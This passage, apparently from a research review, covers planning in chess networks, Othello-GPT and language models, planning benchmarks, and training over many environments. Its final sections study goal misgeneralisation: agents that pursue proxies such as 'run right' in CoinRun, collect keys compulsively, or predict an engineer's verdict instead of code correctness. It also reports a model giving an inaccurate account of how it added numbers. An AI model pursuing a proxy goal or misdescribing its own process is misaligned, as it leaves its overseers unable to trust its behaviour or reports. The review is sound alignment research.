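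Δ*c* = Σ *p*(*m*) [*c*(after *m*) − *c*(before)],

where *p*(*m*) is the probability that the layer gives to move *m*, and *c* is the score for one feature. This is the change in the feature that the layer's choice of moves would produce on average. Early and middle layers favoured moves that threatened the opponent. Later layers gave more weight to protecting their own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

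The researchers then shifted activity in the network's second-to-last layer in a direction that reduced the weight it gave to the opponent's threats. They had derived this direction from ordinary positions. With this change, the network solved 71.7 per cent of the 8,648 puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it solved 519 more than before but failed 129 that it had previously solved.

This is good evidence that the preference for safety causes many of the failures. But the change may have done more than remove an override, because the network also solved 34.4 per cent of the puzzles that no layer had solved before. Puzzles reward aggression more than ordinary games do, so a more aggressive network should solve more of them anyway.

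### How a useful preference causes mistakes

The last layer makes the network much stronger overall, even though it discards these solutions. Its bias toward safe moves may compensate for look-ahead that stops too soon. A sacrifice that looks winning three moves ahead can lose on the fifth, so a bias against sacrifices would prevent many mistakes.

Suppose that look-ahead gives a sacrifice a score 1.5 higher than a quiet move, and that these are the only two moves. The sacrifice then has a probability of 82 per cent. If the last layer subtracts 2 from the score of every sacrifice, that probability falls to 38 per cent, and the network plays the quiet move even though its look-ahead was right.

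Training on the puzzles themselves would not have produced this result. Leela's network learns to match the share of effort that the search spends on each move, and when Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on the 8,648 puzzles, it spent an average of 93.1 per cent on the right move. The positions had probably never occurred in training, so the network applied a preference it had learned from other positions. When Leela plays with its search, the search can correct the error, but the preference slows the correction.

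Lin and colleagues traced a similar mistake in the newer network. White could give checkmate by capturing on h7 with the queen, but the network gave this move a probability of only 28.8 per cent and rated a pawn capture higher. Suppressing the feature that detected White's pawn on g2, which played no part in the checkmate, raised the probability to 90.6 per cent. They concluded that the network gave too much weight to defence. This result comes from a single position, but it is consistent with the larger study.

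Sandmann and colleagues found overridden solutions in several other Leela networks, but tested the cause in only one. They also could not describe exactly how the network produces its preference for safety.

### Many small rules that resemble one ability

A collection of heuristics can also look like a single general method. Othello-GPT is an eight-layer transformer that receives a list of moves in the board game Othello and predicts which moves are legal next. Simple probes can read the whole board from its activity, and changing that internal representation of the board changes its predictions. These results might suggest that the model has learned a compact procedure for updating the board.

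In 2024, researchers found that the Othello network computes the board using many independent rules, each covering a small area. For example, a rule might mark a disc on one square as having changed colour if the latest move and two nearby discs fit a certain pattern. The researchers could not rule out a compact algorithm alongside these rules, but their best guess was that the network used only a "bag of independent heuristics". Vafa and colleagues' later fine-tuning test fits this view, since their Othello transformer tended to group together different boards that allowed the same moves. But a large set of local rules may also be close to the best method available to a network with only eight layers.

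*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) reached a similar conclusion about language models. The researchers identified individual neurons that mattered for arithmetic and classified what each one did. A neuron might favour answers that fell within a certain range or matched a pattern of digits. No single rule of this kind is enough to do a sum, but several together may leave only one likely answer.

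*Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) later extended the idea to comparisons of measurements. It tested several possible explanations of a model's answers, including the correct rule, by how well they predict those answers and the effects of interventions. For example, when a model is asked whether 2 kilometres is longer than 900 metres, a heuristic based only on the numbers would favour 900 metres, and one based only on the units would favour 2 kilometres. The correct rule converts both lengths to the same unit.

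Transformers can also do arithmetic without heuristics. Nanda and colleagues showed in 2023 that a small transformer trained only on modular addition had learned a single trigonometric method, which Varma and colleagues later studied in work on grokking. The difference from language models may come from training, since arithmetic is a small part of what a language model learns, but the networks and tasks also differ in other ways.

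### Search results compressed into a fast policy

Training can also teach a network to reproduce the results of a search without running one. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) took the positions from ten million human chess games on Lichess. They had Stockfish 16, a strong chess program that searches, estimate the chance of winning after every legal move. They then trained transformers to predict these estimates, using the resulting 15.3 billion examples. To play, a transformer rates each legal move and plays the one it rates highest.

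| Player | Tournament rating | Puzzles solved (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Largest transformer, no search | 2,299 | 95.4 |
| AlphaZero's move-choosing network, no search | 1,777 | 56.1 |
| AlphaZero with search | 2,470 | 95.6 |
| Stockfish, as used to produce the examples | 2,711 | 99.8 |

Memorised positions cannot explain the puzzle results, since only 1.33 per cent of the puzzle positions had appeared in training. In a smaller-scale experiment, the larger networks overfitted when trained on 10,000 games but not when trained on 100,000. Ruoss and colleagues measured how well the networks played but not how they chose their moves, so the networks might have learned heuristics, internal look-ahead or both.

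The largest transformer had a Lichess rating of 2,895 in fast games against people and 2,299 in games against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues called the first rating grandmaster level, but *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) cautions that such labels rest on fast online games or matches between programs.

The transformer also sometimes failed to finish games it was winning. The training examples gave every forced checkmate a value of 100 per cent, however many moves it took. The transformer could therefore choose a checkmate in five moves over one in three, then switch to another plan on the next turn. Ruoss and colleagues used Stockfish to choose between the moves in such positions. This failure is weak evidence about whether the transformer can look ahead, because its training did not favour faster wins.

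Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, tested a similar transformer on unusual positions. They trained it to copy Stockfish's best move and removed from its training data all positions that require a pawn promotion, such as those with three white queens.

| Positions | Legal moves (%) | Same move as Stockfish (%) |
|---|---|---|
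| Ordinary | 100 | 56.3 |
| More pieces of one type than normal | 97.2 | 30.5 |
| Shuffled starting positions (Chess960) | 96.5 | 22.7 |
| 2 to 4 rooks and 3 to 15 knights | 90.2 | 2.0 |

The transformer was much better at following the rules than at choosing good moves. The last column makes the decline look larger than it was, because starting positions have many good moves, and the transformer and Stockfish can choose different ones. In puzzles with only one good move at each step, the transformer fully solved 58.8 per cent of the ordinary ones and 54.7 per cent of the unusual ones.

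Complete games gave mixed results. Against five weakened versions of Stockfish, the transformer came third out of six in standard chess and fifth in Chess960. But on Lichess, its ratings in the two games were almost equal (1,550 and 1,571). Mészáros and colleagues suggest that human opponents also rely on familiar patterns and openings, so they too play worse in Chess960, while Stockfish searches the same way from any starting position. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) describes Ruoss and colleagues' own transformer as dropping closer to amateur level in Chess960.

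### Rare positions in the training data

None of these studies varied the training positions and then measured whether look-ahead or heuristics controlled the move. But their results suggest that if heuristics handle the common positions and look-ahead matters mainly in rare ones, the overall variety of the training data may be a poor predictor of which one will decide the move in an unusual position.

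Suppose a preference for safe moves reduces the training error by 0.01 in 99.9 per cent of positions and increases it by 3 in the rest. Averaged over all positions, the reduction is about 0.010 and the increase is 0.003, so training strengthens the preference. Ten times as many positions from the same source would leave these averages unchanged. The preference would increase the average error only if the rare positions made up more than about 0.33 per cent of the data. More data could still help if the network learned from it to recognise when the preference does not apply.

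*Search-contempt* (2025) explains that an ordinary search tends to avoid tricky positions that the network misjudges, so they rarely appear in the games from which it learns. The paper proposes a search that seeks them out. *Beyond Search-Imitation* points out that a network playing without search reaches different positions from those in training games played with search, and could learn from its own games instead.

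One way to test the inference is to train several copies of Leela on the same number of positions, but with different proportions of sound and unsound sacrifices. If a larger share of sound sacrifices led to fewer overridden solutions without changing the look-ahead inside the network, the mix of positions would be affecting whether look-ahead or heuristics determine the move, rather than whether the network can look ahead.

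## Planning in language models and the effect of wider training

The networks that learned to search graphs or push boxes were small, and each learned one kind of task. A language model trains on text about almost every subject, and developers then train it further on mathematics, programming and the use of software tools. It can plan by working out future words or actions in its internal activity during a single pass through its layers, or by writing out possible steps and reading them back before it answers. The graph experiments are most relevant to planning within a single pass, because most of those transformers had to answer in one pass.

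### Why writing adds steps

A language model writes text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word, and runs through all its layers once for each token. Within one run, an operation that uses the result of another has to happen in a later layer, so the number of layers limits how many operations can build on each other in sequence. Each token the model writes is added to the input for the next run, which can then continue from the previous run's result.

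Suppose someone lines up five cups and swaps pairs of them 100 times, and the model has to give the final order. If it writes down the new order after every swap, each step only has to apply one swap. If it doesn't write anything down, it has to combine all 100 swaps inside its layers. It could use fewer layers by combining the swaps in pairs, then combining the pairs, much as the graph transformers merged lists of reachable nodes. But for a long enough list of swaps, any fixed number of layers will probably be too few.

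Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) prove a formal version of this in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*. A transformer with a fixed number of layers that writes *T* intermediate tokens can solve any problem that a circuit of *T* logic gates can solve. Roughly, it writes down the output of one gate at a time. In their experiments, transformers with few layers learned to combine permutations (the cup problem) when they could write intermediate steps. Without those steps, they needed many layers or failed. This was not true of modular addition, because a network can add the parts in parallel.

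The number of reasoning steps a transformer writes affects what it can compute. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) finds that a number of steps proportional to the logarithm of the input's length adds little power, while a number proportional to the length itself adds much more. For an input of 1,000 tokens, that means about ten steps versus about a thousand. According to the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), a transformer with no limit on the number of steps can imitate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) reports a matching pattern in language models, with written reasoning helping on benchmarks that require many sequential steps but not on those that a network can solve in parallel.

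These theorems concern what a transformer could compute with suitable parameters, but training may not find those parameters. Xu and colleagues measured this gap on star graphs, where the model has to name the first node on the route to a goal. With its hidden reasoning switched off, GPT-5.4 could look seven steps ahead after seeing a few examples. When models that had learned the task failed on longer arms, they mostly chose the right arm but named a node too far along it, as if they had traced the route back from the goal and run out of steps. Other models, trained to write out this backward trace, solved graphs that required 20 steps, the longest distance tested, after only 20 training updates. Because the training examples spelled out the method, the result shows that writing out the steps makes a long search easy to carry out, but not whether a model would discover that search unaided.

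### A rhyme chosen before the line

The best-known evidence of planning within a single pass comes from poetry. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, completes rhyming couplets. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". It might have chosen the rhyme only when it reached the end of the second line, or before it started the line.

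To find out, the researchers trained a second network to reproduce the output of part of each layer using 30 million features, most of which are inactive at any moment. Many features respond to a recognisable concept, such as a word or a sound. The researchers could then trace which features contributed to a given output, and through which other features. Because the second network only approximates the original model, they tested each explanation by changing the original model's activity.

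The important features were active at the line break, before the model began the second line. Features for the sound of "grab it" activated features for two possible endings, "rabbit" and "habit". When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote that the hunger was "a powerful habit", so the words leading up to the rhyme changed too. The "rabbit" features also contributed to the word "like", which sets up the comparison with a rabbit. The same kind of change had no effect at other positions in the text.

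They then added features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 randomly chosen poems. The model ended its line with the corresponding word in 70 per cent of cases, although that word usually didn't rhyme. After a first line about moonlight, for example, the model wrote about a meadow's "verdant green".

This is strong evidence that an ending chosen in advance can shape a whole line, but how often this happens is less clear. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they checked, either because the model did not always plan or because their method missed some plans. They also estimate that the method gives a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and they chose to present successful cases.

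The result also meets only part of the definition of planning that Bush and colleagues used for Sokoban. The model represents two possible endings and writes towards one of them, but nobody has shown that it predicts the line each ending would require and compares the two lines, as a planner would. It may instead select the ending that best fits the sound and subject of the first line, then use that ending to guide the words in between.

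### Other models and other sizes

*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* gave the carrot couplet to Gemma-2-2B, which ended its line with "a crunchy habit". The features for "habit" affected the output only at the last word, so Gemma seems to have improvised a rhyme that Claude 3.5 Haiku planned. Gemma did sometimes plan when writing code. In one task it had to sort a list of pairs by their second element, which requires the number 1 later in the line. Suppressing an early feature for "1" made the model close the bracket instead of writing the comma that leads to the sorting rule.

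Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, distinguish two requirements for planning. In forward planning, an internal representation of a later word causes the model to write that word. In backward planning, the same representation also causes the model to write earlier words that prepare for it. A model that completes "The capital of Texas" with "is Austin" may represent "Austin" before it writes "is", but it would write "is" whatever the capital was called, so that representation would be forward planning only.

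In their simplest test of both requirements, a model has to complete "Someone who handles financial records is". The correct article before "accountant" is "an", so the model must compute the noun before it outputs the article. They tested Qwen-3 models with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters. The two smallest always wrote "a". Only the largest wrote "an" in more than 80 per cent of the cases that required it. In a similar task, smaller models computed the right number but did not use it in time to choose the verb, so they still wrote phrases like "there are 1 dog".

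The larger models had features for "accountant" that were active before the article. Setting such features to zero made models write "an" less often, and multiplying them by five made models that had failed write it more often. So even the 4-billion and 8-billion-parameter models had part of the mechanism.

Hanna and Ameisen found little backward planning in couplets, which required planning over a longer distance. The Qwen models mostly began the second line without preparing for a rhyme, then retrieved the rhyme sound from the first line near the end of the second. Changing the features for that sound changed the rhyme in up to about 40 per cent of cases, compared with a normal rhyming rate of about 60 per cent for the largest model. But the words before the new rhyme did not make it any easier to reach.

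Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, reach a more positive conclusion from 23 open models with between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters. They calculated the average difference in activity between first lines with two different rhymes, such as "pain" and "sick", and added it to the model's activity at a single position near the end of the first line. This changed the rhyme at the end of the second line and the words before it. They then removed the first line and the last word of the second, and asked the model to fill in the missing word. If a model had planned for "trick" when it wrote "And stood for years, enduring every", it should return to that sound more often than chance, and all 23 models did.

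The two findings may be compatible. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line when they tested the new wording, so a model could retrieve the rhyme from that line no matter how poorly the second line prepared for it. Removing the first line makes the test more sensitive to slight preparation. That preparation may also cover only the last few words. Hanna and Ameisen found a few features of this kind in their larger models, such as one for "night" that was active before the phrase "in the night".

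The position of the change also matters. Altering the activity at the last word of the first line may give the model a different sound to look up later, which does not require it to have chosen an ending. The line break has no sound, so it is a better place to look for a plan. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, compared the two positions in the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families, with models of up to 70 billion parameters. In the largest model of each family, a probe at the line break could predict the coming rhyme well. But when they replaced the activity there with activity from a couplet with another rhyme, Gemma-3-27B switched to that rhyme in up to 63 per cent of samples, while Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B almost never did. In Gemma-3-27B, five attention heads carried most of the information from the last word to the line break. The experiment used only five pairs of prompts,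 and the success rate varied from 40 to 90 per cent between them, though the contrast with the other two models was clear.

A probe can find information about a future word in a model even if the model does not use it, just as probes of the Sokoban agents sometimes found directions that did not control the next move. *Before the Choice* (2026) adds that signals about options the model did not take have at least three possible explanations. The model may have computed where those options lead, it may represent only how its surroundings are connected, or the probe itself may have learned to reconstruct the answer.

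Larger models within a family tend to plan better, but size alone doesn't determine whether a model plans, since a Llama model with 70 billion parameters lacked a mechanism that a Gemma model with 27 billion had. Further training also seems to matter. Maar and colleagues found stronger signs of planning in models that had gone through instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, than in versions without it. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* found that instruction tuning improved a planning ability that Gemma-2-2B already had in a weaker form. These comparisons show that training after the initial stage can strengthen planning, but not that variety is the cause, because instruction tuning changes the content, format and amount of training together.

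### Planning problems with scrambled names

None of these internal studies covers the strongest current models. Most of the evidence about those models comes from problems they solve with written reasoning. A classical planning problem lists the objects, the starting situation, the goal, and the available actions with their conditions and effects. For example, a problem might start with a truck and a package in Paris, set the goal of getting the package to London, and allow loading, driving and unloading. A program can check whether a proposed plan works.

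A model could solve a planning problem about deliveries by recalling similar text. Researchers replace the names of the objects and actions with unrelated words or random strings so that the model can't rely on what it knows about trucks. The problem stays the same, because every plan that worked before still works under the new names, and a classical planning program solves both versions equally well.

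Early results suggested that language models succeeded at planning problems mostly through recall. *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (2024) took a model trained on Blocksworld, a puzzle about stacking blocks, and tested it on a version with scrambled names. Picking up a block was called "attack", and stacking it was called "overcome". The model produced no valid plans and tended to write the original Blocksworld actions, which the new version did not contain.

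*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025), a study since extended to newer models, found a large change. It tested models without tools on 360 newly generated problems in eight domains. Some problems needed plans of over a thousand steps. Scorpion Maidu, a program that won a track of the 2023 International Planning Competition, had 30 minutes per problem.

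| Solver | Solved with ordinary names (of 360) | Solved with scrambled names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu | 234 | 234 |

Names still help every language model, but Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 6 per cent fewer problems when the names were scrambled, compared with 26 per cent fewer for GPT-5. Gemini also wrote much more reasoning on the scrambled problems, sometimes reaching the limit of 65,536 tokens.

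Scrambling the words in a planning problem leaves its familiar structure in place. In its written reasoning, Gemini often identified Sokoban from the grid and the rules for pushing, even when every name was a random string. It recognised Blocksworld and two other domains in the same way, but never the remaining four. With scrambling, the number of problems solved fell from 104 to 97 in the recognised domains and from 141 to 134 in the others, a loss of seven in each group. This is good evidence that Gemini can work from the stated rules, because it should have done much worse on the unrecognised domains if recognition explained its success.

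A model can work from the rules without comparing alternatives. In Blocksworld, Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the required stacks from the bottom up. This method requires hardly any search and always gives a valid plan, though often a longer one than necessary. The test accepted any valid plan. The language models did especially well in two domains with repetitive sequences of actions. In Sokoban, by contrast, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 15 of 45 problems with ordinary names, compared with 22 for Scorpion Maidu.

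### Unfamiliar games

Planning problems state their rules in full, whereas ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of turn-based games without instructions. A player has to explore to find out what its actions do and how to win, and the score depends on how many actions it takes compared with people. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that when the benchmark launched in March 2026, people could solve all the games and frontier models scored under 1 per cent. Later models at first did no better. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives scores of 0.43 and 0.18 per cent for the two models.

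By November, Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 79 per cent on the standard setup, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026). GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent on the same setup, according to ARC Prize figures quoted in Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026). In about eight months, models had gone from almost complete failure to solving most of an unfamiliar set of games.

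These scores measure a model together with its harness, the software that controls which tools it can reach and what it remembers between requests. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that GPT-6 Astra, released before GPT-6.2, scored 62.7 per cent on the standard harness, where it could carry forward only the notes it chose to keep. It scored 99.9 per cent with a harness that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports the same for GPT-6.2 Astra, which reached 100 per cent only with such a harness. The model's parameters were identical in both setups, so the extra points came from what it could remember, not from a better ability to plan in a single pass.

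Players can also reach a good score in different ways. According to ARC Prize, Tufa Labs won a mid-year prize for open-source entries with a small language model that played by writing and running Python programs. Such programs can do the searching outside the network. Another player might work out the rules by experiment and then follow a simple heuristic, such as "move towards the marked square". A high score does rule out a stored list of moves if the games were new to the model, and a low number of actions makes blind trial and error unlikely.

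The closest public evidence of how the models play is the text they write. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model turned unfamiliar games into short sets of logical rules, in a shorthand of its own, and used fewer actions than the median human player on 96 per cent of levels. Written rules that predict the effects of actions are a world model in the ordinary sense of the term, and they probably played some part in the model's efficient play.

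However, the text may leave out part of the process that produced the action. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) found that researchers could detect a reasoning model's decision to use a tool in its internal activity before the decision appeared in its text. A model's description of its own method can also be wrong. When Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59, it said it had carried the one. Inside the network, one set of features had estimated the sum while another found its last digit.

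### How training on many environments works

Developers now train language models on large collections of environments, and use programs to generate many of them. An environment here is a source of problems with an automatic way to check the answers. An environment for an agent also keeps a state that the agent's actions change. In a simulated shop, for example, the model might look up an order, cancel it and issue a refund. A checker then compares the shop's records with the ones the task required.

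The model attempts each problem several times. Training then makes the tokens in the better attempts more likely and those in the worse attempts less likely. In the simplest version of the method, each attempt's credit is its score minus the average score. If two of eight attempts succeed, and a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the average is 0.25, so each success gets a credit of 0.75 and each failure gets −0.25. If all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed, every credit is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. Problems therefore have to be neither too easy nor too hard, and some systems adjust the difficulty as the model improves.

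Reinforcement learning rewards results, so it strengthens whatever produced them, whether planning or a shortcut that the checker accepts. There is still a reason to expect it to produce more planning than imitating text does. With teacher forcing, the usual way of training on text, a model that wrongly chooses "a" before "accountant" still receives "an" before predicting the next word. In reinforcement learning, the model has to continue from its own mistake. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that this could increase the pressure to plan, though they did not test it.

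### Comparisons that vary the training

*SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (2025) compares supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model imitates example answers, with reinforcement learning (RL). Models trained on an arithmetic card game and a navigation task using street images under one set of rules, and were then tested under different ones. In the card game, for instance, face cards could all count as ten, or count as 11, 12 and 13. Reinforcement learning improved performance under the changed rules and with changed images, while fine-tuning mostly helped under the rules used in training. Some fine-tuning was still necessary first, because without it the models did not produce answers in a stable format.

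This experiment changed the training method but not the variety of tasks, so it shows only that a model can learn something transferable from a narrow range of tasks with a suitable method. The size of the gap also depends on the examples. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) tries to close it by filtering the examples that a model imitates, and notes that imitating a stronger model's answers can match or surpass reinforcement learning in some cases.

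Other experiments vary the environments. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) warns that researchers use "environment scaling" to mean three different things: collecting more attempts at the same tasks, adding tasks under the same rules, and building environments with new rules. Only the third requires an agent to cope with actions that work differently, and the paper argues that current language agents often fail when the rules change.

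*RLVE* (2025) makes the widest comparison, using collections of 1, 4, 16 and 256 environments, with each larger collection containing all the smaller ones. The researchers trained four models on each collection with otherwise identical settings and tested them on 50 environments that were in none of the collections. All four models did better on the test environments when they were trained on more environments. Since the settings were the same, longer training does not explain the improvement. But a larger collection is more likely to contain something close to each test environment, so the result does not show whether the models learned a general method or a wider set of specialised ones.

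*A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) varies the types of training problem while keeping the number of problems fixed. One version of Qwen3-8B trained on 20,000 problems of a single type, working out a program from examples. Another trained on 20,000 problems spread over four types, including that one, and did better on two mathematics tests unlike any of the training problems. This separates variety from the number of problems more directly than any of the other comparisons. However, only one of the four types was used alone. If one of the other three was better preparation for mathematics, training on that type alone might have done as well as the mixture.

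*EnvFactory* (2026) reports an experiment in which models of three sizes learned to use software tools in 50, 75 or 85 environments and were then tested on a separate benchmark of tool use over several turns. More environments helped, with a larger gain from 50 to 75 than from 75 to 85. The paper interprets this as a sign of diminishing returns, perhaps because later environments overlapped with earlier ones. But the first step added 25 environments and the second only ten, so the second gain would be expected to be smaller even if every environment helped equally. The smaller sets may also have contained fewer tasks in total, in which case the experiment does not separate the effect of variety from that of the amount of training data.

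Together, these studies give fairly good evidence that training in a wider range of environments helps language models succeed in new ones, at least in models of up to about 8 billion parameters and over the ranges tested. They don't show how it helps, because all of them measured success and none examined the models' internal activity for planning. More environments could have taught the models to predict the effects of actions, but could also have taught better habits that require no prediction, such as reading a tool's description before using it or checking an answer before submitting it.

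### What developers have not published

For the strongest models, there is no public evidence even that wider training is linked to success on new tasks. Their developers do not publish full lists of training environments, the share of training spent on each, or comparisons in which only the range of environments changes. Corrêa and colleagues think that training for reasoning probably explains GPT-5's lead over GPT-4.1 on planning problems, but they infer this from OpenAI's general description of the model.

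The same gap affects the ARC-AGI-3 results. Between March and November 2026, developers may have added many more kinds of game to their training, trained for longer on the same kinds, used larger models, or improved how models keep track of earlier reasoning. Any of these changes could have raised the scores. If the training included many generated games that resemble those in the benchmark, a high score would also be weaker evidence that a model can handle unfamiliar rules. Outside researchers cannot tell how much each change contributed without training comparable models, which only a few companies can afford.

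## Which goal a trained agent pursues in new situations

Training in more environments can make an agent better at reaching goals without determining which goal it will pursue. For example, if a maze's exit is always in the top right corner, varying the walls does not teach an agent to prefer the exit to the corner.

The same ambiguity can arise outside mazes. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) gives the example of a model trained to predict whether code is correct, using labels that are always right. The model could learn to judge the code itself or to predict what a human engineer would say about it. Both strategies score perfectly in training but give different answers on code that fools the engineer.

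### Losing an ability or pursuing the wrong goal

An agent can fail in a new situation because it no longer acts competently, or because it competently pursues a proxy goal. The second failure is called goal misgeneralisation.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma et al., 2022) shows both failures in one agent. The agent had learned to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed between episodes, usually by following an expert bot that knew the order. When the researchers flipped the agent's view vertically, it got stuck near the top of the map. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent steered around obstacles as well as before but followed the bot from one penalty to the next. It scored far worse than random movement would have, even though its input included the rewards it had just received.

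Under Shah and colleagues' definition, the agent must still be able to do the intended task in the new situation, perhaps after a little further training, but its behaviour fits some other goal. The network does not have to represent that goal internally. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, use a similar definition for reinforcement learning, in which the agent earns low reward but acts as if it were pursuing a different reward. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that they do not formally define "low", so borderline cases are a matter of judgement.

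Langosco and colleagues argue that goal misgeneralisation requires varied training. An agent that has memorised sequences of moves will fail in a new level because it has no general ability to use in pursuit of the wrong goal. More varied training can therefore replace this failure with goal misgeneralisation.

### The coin at the end of the level

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun. In its original version, the coin always lies at the far right of the level, and collecting it earns the only reward. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 such levels, then moved the coin to random places that the agents could reach. The agents still avoided the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

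An agent that runs right will sometimes touch the coin by accident. In a replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent collected the coin in 59.13 per cent of levels, and a baseline agent in 55.50 per cent. Better avoidance of monsters and lava could explain this small difference, so there is little sign that the trained agent was aiming for the coin.

The agent might have learned to run right or to reach the wall at the end. To find out which, Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and ran through it every time. But the part of the network that estimates future reward gave its highest values just before the wall, and whether a coin was visible made no clear difference to those values. The part that chooses actions had therefore learned running right as a proxy for the coin, while the part that estimates reward had learned reaching the wall.

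The researchers also trained agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. Agents missed the coin much less often when its position was random in just 2 per cent of levels, and even less often when that share was larger.

### Variety that does not separate the goals

Varying the positions of platforms, saws and enemies in CoinRun doesn't affect whether an agent learns to "get the coin" or "run right", because both goals earn the full reward in every level. Which one the agent learns then depends on which its network picks up more easily. Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn a proxy such as "run right" when it uses simpler features than the intended goal or gives more frequent feedback.

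A few levels that separate the goals may not be enough. If they make up a share *a* of the training levels, and pursuing the wrong goal costs *c* in each of them, the average training loss from the wrong goal is

*a* × *c*.

With *a* = 1 per cent and *c* = 1, an agent with the wrong goal loses an average of 0.01. It scores 0.99 where a perfect agent scores 1, and its developers might blame the difference on a few difficult levels. If every situation in deployment separates the goals, the same agent loses 1. Increasing the training set from 100,000 levels to a million raises the number of levels that separate the goals from 1,000 to 10,000, but the average training loss stays at 0.01. Raising the share of such levels to 10 per cent increases the average training loss to 0.1.

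An agent can keep pursuing a proxy that does not perfectly match the intended goal. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese in mazes and gradually enlarged the region around the top right corner where the cheese could appear. The agents became better at finding cheese elsewhere, but they continued to use location as a proxy until the region was quite large.

In another game, agents earned rewards for opening chests, and each chest required a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the agents went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Sometimes they spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the key icons in their inventory display.

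Training variety helps when it includes situations where the goals conflict. In a grid game from Shah and colleagues, agents earned rewards for eating apples and could pick up shields against monsters. Agents trained on 25-step episodes almost always had monsters around them. In longer tests, they kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone, even though this meant eating fewer apples. Training on 100-step episodes fixed this because those episodes included periods without monsters.

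A language model can make a similar mistake from examples in its input. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters, ten example sums, each with two unknown values that it had to ask the user for. When they gave it 6 + 2, which has no unknown values, it asked for the value of 6. The examples were consistent both with asking only for unknown values and with always asking a question before answering.

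Developers can add the missing cases once they know about them, but many things never change during training. Shah and colleagues describe a hypothetical scheduling assistant, trained before the COVID-19 pandemic, that learns to book restaurants rather than to arrange meetings wherever its user prefers. Few developers would have thought to include a pandemic in the training data.

### Training on the levels where the agent does worst

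One response is to let the training process look for the missing cases. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, use regret, the difference between the best possible score on a level and the agent's score:

*G*(π, θ) = max *V*(π′, θ) − *V*(π, θ).

Here *V* is the expected score, π is the agent's policy, θ is the level, and the maximum is over all policies π′. A procedure called an "adversary" searches for training levels with the highest regret, and the agent learns to reduce its regret on them. In the example above, the agent with the wrong goal has a regret of 0 on 99 per cent of levels and 1 on the rest. If the adversary chooses only levels where the regret is 1, the agent's average regret in training rises from 0.01 to 1, and the agent can reduce it only by pursuing the intended goal.

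Choosing the levels where the agent scores lowest would not work, because many of them may be impossible. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried this in mazes, in most runs about 80 per cent of the levels the adversary stored were unsolvable, and the agents did badly even on ordinary levels. An impossible level has no regret, because no agent could do better on it.

They prove that if an agent's worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest achievable, its average score is within ε of the best possible on any mixture of the same levels. With ε = 0.01, such an agent loses at most 0.01, even if the proxy and intended goals call for different behavior in every level it later meets. Training on a fixed mixture doesn't give this guarantee. They also prove that if the goals differ in this way in at most a fraction ε of the mixture, a policy can pursue the proxy goal everywhere and still come within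 ε of the best training score. This proof doesn't show that training will find such a policy.

The guarantee does not require anyone to know the proxy goal in advance. It does assume that:

- the adversary can generate every kind of level that will matter later;
- it always finds the levels with the highest regret (a less accurate adversary weakens the guarantee in proportion);
- training brings the agent close to the lowest possible worst-case regret;
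- the reward is correct even in unusual levels.

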